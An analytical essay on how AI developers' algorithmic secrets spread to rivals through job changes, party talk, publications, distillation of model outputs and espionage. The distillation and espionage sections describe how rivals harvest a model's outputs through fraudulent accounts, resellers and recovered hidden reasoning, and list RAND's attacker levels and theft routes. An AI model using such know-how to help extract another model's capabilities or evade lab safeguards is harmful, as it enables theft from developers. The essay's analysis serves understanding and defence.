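A court can order a company to return documents and stop using them, and it can temporarily keep a named person off a project. The threat of a suit also gives careful employers a reason to tell new staff to bring nothing from their old jobs. In Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026), Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, said that hiring hundreds of Apple's employees is legal in California, but using documents they took with them would be a problem.

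A court can't make a researcher forget which experiments failed. Apple has argued that each day without a court order lets OpenAI build more of Apple's knowledge into its own designs, making the harm "increasingly more difficult to unwind", according to a filing quoted by 9to5Mac. The same argument would apply more strongly to AI models, because a training trick that improves one model may shape the data, settings and staff habits behind the next, and a judge could hardly order a company to remove that influence.

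Courts are also slow. xAI's suit against OpenAI took nine months to reach its final dismissal, and Apple waited three months for OpenAI's promise. These times are normal for lawsuits, but an algorithmic insight can lose its value within weeks, so a company might win its case long after the secret had become worthless.

A Texas case shows how a secret can lose its value without leaking. CreateAI, which had developed self-driving trucks, sued Bot Auto, a company that CreateAI's former chief executive had founded. Brown (2026) explains the ruling in *What happens to a trade secret when technology moves on?* CreateAI had spent heavily on methods for labeling road images by hand to train several convolutional neural networks, an older design for recognizing images. Bot Auto used one transformer, which needed far less labeling. In September 2026 an appeals court upheld a lower court's refusal to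 issue a temporary order against Bot Auto, partly because the old methods were of little use for the new design. The appeals court did not decide the whole case. Still, a founder who left CreateAI and remembered its labeling system would have gained little from it.

A rival may also say it found the method on its own, which is often plausible in AI. In July 2026 the federal appeals court that covers California made that easier to argue. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict*, the court overturned a $40 million verdict because the judge had told the jury that the defendant must prove the claimed secrets could have been discovered lawfully.

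### Talk between people who still work for rivals

Insights can also move between companies when nobody changes jobs. Researchers at rival developers have previously studied or worked together, and they share houses, date one another and meet at conferences. Shawn Wang, Fanelli's co-host, told Schneider and Hauser that the methods of secretive labs get out through "just San Francisco parties". He said the community is so small that any valuable idea gets out because everyone talks about it, though sometimes in an altered form. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, complained in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that people who knew the labs' most important secrets chattered at the city's parties.

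Wang and Aschenbrenner were both in a position to know how much leaks, but neither measured it. People can't count the secrets they never heard, so such accounts probably exaggerate how much gets out. Wang himself said that outsiders were learning less and less about what the big labs were doing.

The best-known example concerns GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, about whose design OpenAI published almost nothing. That June the programmer George Hotz said on the podcast Latent Space that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts, a model with several specialized sub-networks of which only a few work on any given word. Many people in the field came to believe this, though OpenAI did not confirm it. Google researchers had published the technique years earlier, so the news was that OpenAI had apparently used it in its largest model. That kind of gossip can be very useful, because a researcher who hears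 which of many promising ideas a rival has adopted can skip most of the testing. But the rumor did not explain how to train such a model, and it reached the public ten months after GPT-4 had finished training.

The economist Eric von Hippel found a more deliberate trade in know-how among American steel minimills, which melt scrap in small plants. For *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1987), he interviewed managers at these companies. At nearly all of them, engineers who got stuck on a problem would call someone they knew at a competitor. The competitor usually helped and expected help in return. Some companies even trained a rival's workers, and none of this help involved a contract or a bill.

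Von Hippel showed when swapping know-how pays for rival companies. Let R be the profit a company makes from a piece of know-how that its rival also has, and let ΔR be the extra profit it makes while its rival lacks that piece. If two companies each have a different piece and keep it to themselves, each earns R + ΔR. If they swap, each earns 2R, because each has both pieces but no exclusivity. So swapping pays when R is larger than ΔR. With R = 10 and ΔR = 4, each company earns 20 by swapping and 14 by refusing. With ΔR = 30, it earns 20 by swapping and 40 by refusing. A company that takes its rival's know-how and gives nothing back earns the most, 2R + ΔR, so the arrangement lasts only if engineers expect to need each other again.

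Engineers can trade small AI tricks with little harm to their employers. A better way to recover when a chip fails during a training run, for example, is useful to everyone and gives no one a decisive edge. But a company would lose a great deal by sharing the first working method for training reasoning models. Takeoff would make more insights worth keeping secret, since even a small exclusive gain could then compound. Von Hippel described aerospace engineers who recognized such differences. They stopped trading know-how while their companies competed for a contract and started again once one of the companies had won it.

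At a party, though, the researcher who talks gets a useful answer, a reputation for being well informed or perhaps a job offer, while the employer bears the loss. AI researchers often own shares worth millions of dollars, which gives them some reason to be careful, but a single leak rarely changes the value of those shares noticeably.

### Evidence from Silicon Valley

Researchers have studied for decades how job changes and after-work talk spread knowledge between companies, mostly to explain why Silicon Valley outgrew other places. The standard study is AnnaLee Saxenian's *Regional Advantage* (1994), which uses interviews and economic records to compare Silicon Valley with the belt of technology companies along Route 128 outside Boston. In 1975 Silicon Valley had about 117,000 technology jobs and Route 128 had about 99,000. Over the next fifteen years Silicon Valley added about 150,000,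 roughly three times as many as Route 128.

Saxenian's explanation was partly cultural. The large Massachusetts companies kept their work in-house and expected loyalty, whereas Californian engineers often changed jobs and discussed their work with people at other companies. Annual employee turnover at Silicon Valley's electronics companies averaged more than 35 percent in the 1970s. But a comparison of two regions can't isolate one cause. Route 128 depended more on minicomputers, which personal computers and workstations displaced in the 1980s, and it would probably have suffered even if its engineers had talked more across companies.

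In *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999), the law professor Ronald Gilson argued that the culture arose because California, unlike Massachusetts, did not enforce non-competes. He reasoned that companies would not have given up non-competes by choice, since each would prefer to keep its own staff while hiring freely from others. He considered California's ban a historical accident, because legislators had passed it long before there was an electronics industry. He also thought that trade-secret suits were too slow, costly and uncertain to replace non-competes, and xAI's experience so far supports this.

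Gilson made a legal and historical argument but didn't test it statistically. Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer did so in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006), using monthly American survey data. They found that college-educated men in Silicon Valley's computer industry changed employers about 40 percent more often than the average for that industry. The rate was also high in computer clusters elsewhere in California, as Gilson would predict. But they found no such pattern in other Californian industries, so the law can't be the whole explanation.

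A 1985 change of law in Michigan gives cleaner evidence. Legislators repealed an old statute that had banned non-competes, apparently without realizing they had done so. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), used patents to track inventors between employers and found that Michigan's inventors became about 8 percent less likely to change jobs, compared with inventors in states that still refused to enforce non-competes. The drop was larger for inventors with narrow specialties, the group that most resembles researchers who train very large models.

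Since OpenAI and Anthropic operate under the California rule that Gilson wrote about, his argument applies to them almost directly. But he and Saxenian were explaining why a region prospered, and a region can prosper whether or not its leading company keeps its lead. Silicon Valley's history includes both outcomes. Fairchild Semiconductor led the early chip industry and lost its place after its engineers left to found competitors, including Intel and AMD. Intel then dominated the market for personal-computer processors for decades, a few miles from AMD and under the same law. AMD could hire Intel's engineers, but for most of that time it could not match Intel's spending on factories. An advantage in compute may help a leading AI developer stay ahead in the same way.

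In *The Returns to Face-to-Face Interactions* (2022), David Atkin, Keith Chen and Anton Popov used smartphone location data to see when employees of different Silicon Valley companies were in the same place at the same time, and compared this with how often the companies cited each other's patents. Companies whose employees met more often also cited each other more often. This could be because companies in related fields have reasons both to meet and to cite. To get around that, the researchers looked at meetings between workers at neighboring businesses in unrelated industries. If those workers also crossed paths often, geography was probably bringing people together, rather than a shared interest in the same technology. The meetings that geography brought about still led to more citations.

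OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters within about two miles of each other, so such accidental meetings must be common between their staffs. But the study relies on phone locations, which don't reveal what people said, and on patents, which are public. A developer that learns an unpublished training trick over coffee has no reason to cite it. The study shows that meetings help knowledge spread between companies, but not how much of that knowledge is secret.

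Parties and job changes in San Francisco spread insights more among the developers there than to developers elsewhere. A researcher at DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, China, has fewer friends at OpenAI to ask and can't easily take a job there for a year. Unless a government recruits an insider, a developer that far away depends mainly on what the leading labs publish and release.

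## Papers, open models and training on a rival's outputs

A developer with no personal contacts at rival companies can still read their papers, download their open models and pay for their products. A paper describes a method and gives some evidence that it works, which helps a rival decide which idea to try next. But papers leave out much of what the rival would need to reproduce the result.

An open-weight release gives away more. Anyone can download the weights, and the developer also has to reveal the architecture, because nobody can run the weights without knowing it. Outsiders can then study the model's internals, train it further and see the probability it assigns to every possible next word. They also benefit from the computing power used to train it. Fanelli told Schneider and Hauser that a company could adapt a free model from Meta or Mistral for about a thousand dollars instead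 of spending $20 million to train one. A release rarely includes the training data or training code, although a technical report may describe them.

Outsiders who can use a product but not download it mainly learn that something is possible. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one lab has succeeded, others know that the effort can work and assign more people to it. When academics built RoseTTAFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, they knew only the outline of DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which had just won the field's main contest. RoseTTAFold still averaged about 80 percent on the contest's proteins, compared with 90 percent for AlphaFold 2.

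### The leading labs stop publishing their methods

A 2017 Google paper described the transformer in enough detail for other developers to build their own. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 disclosed the model's size (175 billion weights), its architecture and the mix of text it learned from. In 2022 DeepMind published evidence that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. DeepMind had trained more than 400 models to establish this, and its rivals could correct the mistake without repeating those experiments.

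OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 covered the model's exam scores and safety tests at length but omitted its size, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as the reasons. Wang told Schneider and Hauser that by August 2024 Anthropic was publishing a lot of research on how to interpret models but nothing on how it built Claude. Google DeepMind still published many papers but did not release the models they described.

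DeepMind then tightened its publication rules as well. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that it had begun to hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and to require more approvals before publication. One researcher there could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper under the new rules. Under a six-month embargo, a rival that has no other way to learn a method learns it six months later.

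In 2026 the leading American labs still publish test scores, safety evaluations and sometimes the size of a gain, as Meta did when it announced how much compute its new training methods had saved. They rarely explain how they achieved these results. Meta had been the main American advocate of open weights, and Mark Zuckerberg wrote an essay in July 2024 titled *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*. By April 2026, though, Epoch AI was citing reports that Meta's next generation of models would be closed, with open versions promised "eventually".

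### The developers that still publish

Most of the detailed public accounts of how to build a strong language model now come from China. DeepSeek's reports introduced multi-head latent attention, which compresses the data a model stores about the text it has already read, so that long documents take up less memory. They also introduced GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less computation. The model writes several answers to one question, and training favors those that score above the group's average. DeepSeek's January 2025 report on its R1 reasoning model also described two approaches that had failed, knowledge a rival usually has to hire someone to get.

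Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, published a report in March 2026 on a new way for a model's layers to pass information to later layers. It used the method in Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights released that July. According to Moonshot's own figures, reported in the Chinese business newspaper article *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026), the method makes the finished model 25 percent more efficient to run, and K3's design changes together make scaling about 2.5 times as efficient as in its predecessor, K2.

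Wang described openness as a recruiting tool for Meta and free marketing for Mistral, which kept its better models closed. Alibaba likewise releases most of its Qwen models but keeps the best ones closed. Companies also copy one another's policies, and Baidu cited DeepSeek's example when it opened ERNIE 4.5. These choices could reverse quickly if a Chinese developer took the lead and had more to lose by publishing.

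OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can read all of this and publish little in return, so for now publication does little to close the gap.

Nanochat, a small language model whose code the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released, gives a rough measure of how much developers can gain from public research. It matches OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, whereas GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post from February 2026, splits this 600-fold saving into about 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 8-fold from better data, 5-fold from better learning algorithms and 2.5-fold from tuning the software to the chips. Excluding hardware, public methods and data cut the cost 100-fold in seven years, or a little under twofold a year. That is slower than the threefold yearly gain estimated for the industry as a whole. But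 the split is a guess by an author who admits to having no experience of training language models, and results for a model this small may not carry over to large ones.

### How distillation works

Distillation lets a developer benefit from a rival's methods without learning what they are. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving every possible next token a probability. In the original form of distillation, a "student" model learns to match the probabilities of a stronger "teacher". Suppose that after "the soup was too" the teacher gives "hot" 60 percent, "salty" 30 percent and everything else 10 percent. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to these, by minimizing −Σ p ln q, where p is the teacher's probability for each token and q is the student's.

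A rival that uses the teacher through a paid service usually sees only the chosen word, "hot". It can then only train the student to raise its probability q for that word, by minimizing −ln q. The error is 1.6 if the student gives "hot" 20 percent and 0.5 if it gives 60 percent. This example doesn't show that "salty" was a good second choice, so the student needs more examples to learn as much.

The rival writes or collects many questions in the areas where its model is weak, sends them to the teacher, and saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them. It throws out bad answers, such as math solutions that end in the wrong number, and trains its own model to predict the rest token by token. The teacher can also score several answers written by the rival's model, which is then trained with reinforcement learning to produce answers that score high.

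The student picks up the teacher's behavior but not the method that produced it. If a lab invents a form of reinforcement learning that makes its model check its own algebra, the model's written solutions will contain the checks, and a student trained on them will start checking too. The rival still won't know how the lab got its model to do this, so it can't use the method to train a model better than the teacher. For the same reason, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* counts distillation as an improvement in data, separate from better learning algorithms. Like a thief who has copied a model's weights, the rival has to copy again when the next model appears.

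A strong model can also help its user do research. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), staff at Alibaba used Claude to build reinforcement learning environments and work on model architecture. A rival that uses a model this way may develop its own insights, which distillation alone wouldn't give it.

### What the student loses

DeepSeek demonstrated distillation on its own R1 model. It collected 800,000 examples of R1's work, averaging perhaps 5,000 tokens each, or about 4 billion tokens in all, and used them to train several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. These had already learned from up to 18 trillion tokens of ordinary training data, so R1's reasoning took up a tiny share of what they read. Epoch AI compares the resulting scores on competition mathematics (AIME and the easier MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA):

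| Model | Active weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student scored almost two thirds lower than the teacher on AIME but only about a seventh lower on MATH, so an easy test can miss most of the loss in ability. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities.

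Broader comparisons give mixed results. People who compared answers from GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini preferred the larger model only about 56 percent of the time, but OpenAI's mini models often do worse at recalling facts. Epoch AI doubts that distillation alone can produce good reasoning across many kinds of task. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that such reasoning usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own mistakes, and a follower has to build and pay for that training itself.

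### Anthropic's accusations

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid this use. It traced the accounts through network addresses, technical details of the requests and, in Moonshot's case, matches with the public profiles of senior staff. All three companies targeted Claude's skill at coding, reasoning or using software tools, and DeepSeek also used Claude as a grader.

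MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges. Using a round figure of 10 million exchanges and Lambert's guess of 10,000 tokens per exchange, Epoch AI estimated that MiniMax might have collected 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek needed to distill R1. Lambert thought this much data could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

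In June, Anthropic told American lawmakers that people affiliated with Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks. Its September report named seven Chinese companies and gave much larger totals:

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
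| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | none | over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | none | over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no total |
| SenseTime | none | no total |

These totals overstate how much the companies distilled. Zhipu used many of its exchanges to clean data it had already collected. Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing their own customers' requests to Claude and returning Claude's answers as their own. It says both saved some of those exchanges for training, but an exchange about a customer's spreadsheet may teach a model little.

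SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a shell company that resells access to American models, apparently so it could keep the conversations.

### Replies from China, and doubts about the evidence

In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) reported Anthropic's June accusation against Alibaba for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper by then. The article quoted Tian Feng, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

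The dispute grew sharper in July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. On July 21, Moonshot's head of enterprise business denied rumors that K3 was a distilled copy and credited its architecture. The next day the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to build K3. A Moonshot employee pointed out that Fable had gone public on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that the company had trained a frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS". *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes researchers who called the accusation political and said that nobody holds a copyright in a model's output.

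The joke doesn't settle the matter, because developers usually add distilled data late in training, when a few weeks may be enough. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, also describes Anthropic as restoring access to Fable after the government lifted export controls, so some customers had used it before July. But Anthropic's account of Moonshot's campaign names only Opus models, which weakens the claim about Fable. Dean Ball, a critic of K3 who leads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, conceded that K3's performance could not have come from distillation. He objected instead that open-weight models cut into the profits of frontier developers.

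In September the NSA, CISA and FBI went further than Anthropic had. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they called distillation the "critical core" of how six Chinese companies develop models, and repeated the claim about Fable. The agencies inferred distillation's importance from the scale of the campaigns, which shows how much the companies wanted the data but not how much it improved their models.

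The agencies' dates are also inconsistent. They say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Neither GPT-5 nor Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been released by mid-2025, and DeepSeek had first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later updates to V3 and R1. They also list one of OpenAI's open-weight models, which anyone may download and train on, among those Moonshot used.

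China's Ministry of Commerce said the American charges lacked evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*). In September it said the charges had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). Its claim about American companies is plausible, since anyone can distill an open-weight model, but the ministry named none.

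Anthropic has reasons to stress the threat. It supports limits on chip exports to China and argues that progress by Chinese labs looks like a failure of those limits only because people overlook distillation. It also hasn't published most of the account records behind its accusations. But its claims are specific enough for the accused companies to rebut in detail, which general denials don't do. Most likely, several Chinese developers distill American models on a large scale, and this improves their post-training considerably. They still have to design their models and train them on trillions of tokens themselves.

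### What labs do to prevent it

Developers can hide the most useful part of the output. OpenAI has kept the raw reasoning of its reasoning models from users since releasing the first in September 2024, and Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning. Anthropic also uses classifiers to look for distillation in its traffic, blocks the requests it catches, and asks suspicious customers to prove their identity. It tries to trace networks of accounts to the company behind them, because banning accounts one at a time achieves little. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second set.

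The American agencies also advise developers to make subtle changes to the answers they give suspected distillers, so that the data is less useful for training. Anthropic said in February that it was working on safeguards of this kind. A developer that wrongly suspects a customer would then be selling them worse answers without telling them.

Some rivals have found ways to recover hidden reasoning. Others don't need to query the model, because they can buy conversations from resellers. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers this route much harder to block than direct queries. Uren describes a large gray market that sells American AI services to students, programmers and companies in China, often at 70 to 90 percent below the official price. The resellers can charge so little partly because they sell their customers'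 conversations to AI developers. Uren expects American countermeasures to have limited effect, since most of the market's customers have nothing to do with distillation and would keep it in business.

Distillation is also fast. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day. If each held 10,000 tokens, Alibaba would have needed a little over three hours to collect as much data as DeepSeek used to distill R1. Kokotajlo expected leaks to continue at a human pace during takeoff. Distillation could instead speed up along with the models, although the student model would still need time to train.

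Safeguards on one model can also lead a rival to copy a different one. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to copy Fable's skill at finding security flaws, gave up because of Fable's protections, and switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill Mythos 5, which it doesn't offer to the general public.

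## Espionage against AI developers

A rival that distills a model learns to imitate its answers, but a spy may learn how its developer built it. Insights are also easier to steal than models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so a copy is about 2.8 terabytes even at one byte per weight. A thief stealing a secret model of that size would have to move all that data out of a data center unnoticed. A page of notes on how to train the model is about three kilobytes, roughly a billionth as much, and someone could memorize its contents or overhear them in a meeting.

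A thief may be able to steal an algorithmic insight just by watching a screen or listening to a conversation. Stealing model weights is far more complicated, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that such spying would be at most one step in it. An insight can also be stolen by an employee who is authorized to know it and passes it to someone who isn't.

### How RAND's experts rated the threat

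Ten experts came to RAND's workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten more contributed separately. They worked in security engineering, AI research and safety, and hardware and software security. Before the workshop, they assessed what attackers of different strengths could do. RAND had already defined five levels of attacker for a 2024 study on protecting model weights:

| Level | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget |
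|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyist hacker | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate, industrial spies or an insider | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading intelligence agency, standard operation | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | Most capable states, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

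RAND groups insiders with criminal syndicates because the two cost about as much to defend against. An insider has much less money and skill but already works at the company. RAND also estimates that the top countries can each run more than 100 Level 4 operations a year, so spying on a handful of AI companies would use little of that capacity. One such operation has a budget of $10 million, a tenth of the signing bonuses that Sam Altman said Meta had offered OpenAI staff.

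Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed 44 ways to obtain insights and sorted them into nine categories, including hacking, stolen login details, human sources, physical access and attacks through suppliers. They took 38 from the earlier study and added six that matter especially for insights, five of which depend on people talking or on someone watching or listening. The experts judged, yes or no, whether each attack was feasible for each level of attacker, and the researchers converted the totals into scores from 1 to 5. A high score means that most of the experts thought an attack feasible, but doesn't mean that it would usually succeed.

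The experts worried most about human sources. This category includes bribery, extortion and planted job applicants, but also employees who let something slip over dinner or in a conference talk. Ordinary talk of this kind already spreads insights around San Francisco.

The experts also rated several routes as feasible even for a Level 1 attacker: exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees, tricking staff, and tampering with outside software that the company uses. These routes require little skill because they work mainly through the defender's mistakes. Tampering with hardware is much harder, and the experts doubted that attackers at the two lowest levels could do it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also warn about a company's own AI tools, such as a coding assistant that can read the whole codebase and may show an employee work that the company meant to keep from that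 person.

### The case against Linwei Ding

Court cases give firmer evidence than expert ratings, though only about thieves who got caught. The best documented case is that of Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company and began to set up his own, Zhisuan. He promised potential investors that he would build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's technology. In December 2023 he downloaded the files to his own computer, and he resigned within two weeks.

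Prosecutors charged Ding with seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, a heavier offense that requires a link to a foreign government. A San Francisco jury convicted him on all fourteen counts in January 2026, and the FBI called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Ding's known ties were to Chinese companies, and The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that a commercial recipient in China "is not the government of China".

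The seven theft convictions stand, though Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. He could have received up to ten years on each count. On September 1 Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay almost $190,000 in restitution. The fine was $2,500 according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, but $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026).

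The American government has since accused others of involvement in the theft. On October 19 the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Chinese startup investor. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that they were accused of taking part in or supporting significant theft of trade secrets. The department can impose such sanctions without proving its case at trial.

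Ding's files described Google's specialized AI chips, the links between them, and the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer. The government counted 105 of the documents as trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*. Chip designs are not algorithmic insights in RAND's sense, although the know-how in the software probably is. According to the Justice Department's description, none of the material covered how Google designs or trains its language models. The department also said that Ding promised investors a supercomputer, but not that he had built one. The case therefore shows that an employee could copy Google's secrets for eleven months and keep his job for most of another year, but it does not show that any Chinese developer gained from them.

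According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, Judge Chhabria called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Ding left a trail because he copied files. Someone who memorized a training recipe and repeated it to a friend would leave much less evidence, so prosecutions probably overstate the share of spying that involves documents. Prosecutions also come late, and in this case the judge sentenced Ding more than three years after his last upload.

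### A recording device at OpenAI, and official warnings

On October 13, 2026, American authorities announced a case much closer to what the RAND experts had feared. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes an OpenAI employee accused of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. A hidden recorder would be nearly useless for stealing model weights, but it could capture a conversation about an algorithmic insight.

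So far this is only an allegation. The charge does not require prosecutors to show that the employee worked for a government, and a person's nationality is not evidence that they did. *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026) reported the next day on a court filing about the engineer's travel plans. The ticket may matter to a judge deciding on bail, but it doesn't show who would have received the recordings.

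Antipov's *Мишень номер один — не Пентагон, а стартапы* (2026) reported in July that speakers at a congressional hearing had accused American intelligence agencies of doing too little to protect private companies from Chinese spying. In November, The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026) described a US intelligence warning that China was mobilizing its government, private companies and citizens to steal AI and chip technology, through seduction as well as hacking.

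These warnings may rest on good secret evidence, but outsiders can't check it, and evidence of attempts doesn't show that they succeeded. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI is more specific, listing the American models that each company targeted (Stan 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). The agencies call the companies' tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" (Kelley 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*), but those tactics are distillation, not theft of the methods themselves.

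### Aschenbrenner's case for guarding insights first

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner makes the best-known argument that AI developers need far better protection from spies. He thought that stealing GPT-4's weights without the methods used to train it would have done little for China in 2024. Stealing weights would matter much more once a model could do AI research, because the thief could then start a takeoff of its own. But researchers were already working on the methods for building such a model. Aschenbrenner argued that developers would soon run short of text to train on and were trying to get around the shortage with reinforcement learning and artificially generated data. A country without those methods would be stuck. He concluded that developers need to protect insights well enough to stop a state years before they need to protect weights that well.

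He valued the insights at 10 to 100 times the leader's compute. He estimated that algorithms improve by about half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of 3.2, so a tenfold advantage corresponds to two years of exclusive progress and a hundredfold advantage to four. Export controls perhaps tripled Chinese developers' computing costs. On these figures, a leak of one year's insights would cancel the effect of the controls.

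Aschenbrenner thought the labs could protect their secrets. Thousands of people there had access to important ones, but perhaps only dozens needed the implementation details of any particular breakthrough. He pointed to quantitative trading firms, which keep their strategies secret even though an employee could reveal them in an hour's conversation. But many of these firms can hold departing staff to long non-competes, which a developer in California cannot do.

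RAND's framework partly conflicts with Aschenbrenner's order of priorities. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues build the protection of insights on the protection of weights, because a stolen model can reveal some of the methods that produced it. A company that guarded its training recipe against a foreign state but left its models exposed would still leak part of the recipe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also say a company might reasonably protect its weights at Level 4 and its insights only at Level 2, if it judged the weights to be the likelier target. They don't recommend prioritizing either one, and Aschenbrenner's point still holds for insights that a finished model doesn't reveal.

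He considered the objection that strict security slows research. He replied that a single company might lose ground by accepting a 10 percent slowdown, but that a country would do better to make 90 percent of the progress and keep it secret than to make all of it and have it stolen. This assumes that the security works and that the slowdown is only about 10 percent.

Others told Aschenbrenner that the United States would stay ahead even if its secrets leaked, because it would move faster in other ways. He doubted this, since China might be able to build larger data centers. He also thought that a lead of one or two years would let the leader slow down to make its systems safe, while a lead of one or two months would force it to race.

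### Whether the secrets reached China

Aschenbrenner forecast in June 2024 that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. One of the methods he had in mind reached China in that time. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which relied on large-scale reinforcement learning, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1, trained in a similar way, four months later.

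DeepSeek could have developed R1 without espionage. It had published GRPO, the reinforcement learning method it used for R1, in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released its model. Anyone who used OpenAI's model could then see that long reasoning worked. The forecast was right if it meant only that China would soon have the breakthrough, but the public evidence doesn't show that China stole it. That evidence is weak either way, because court records don't include spies who weren't caught.

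Some people assumed in 2024 that China had already stolen American labs' secrets, including the investor Marc Andreessen, whom Aschenbrenner quotes. He supposed that the labs were "fully penetrated" and that China was downloading their research and code every night. Chinese companies' later behavior doesn't fit this well. A company with a stolen copy of Claude could question it without limit and see the probability of every word. According to Anthropic, Alibaba instead ran thousands of fraudulent accounts, and SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations. This is fairly strong evidence that neither company had the weights. It is weaker evidence that they hadn't stolen algorithmic insights, since a developer with stolen training methods would still want the training data that distillation supplies.

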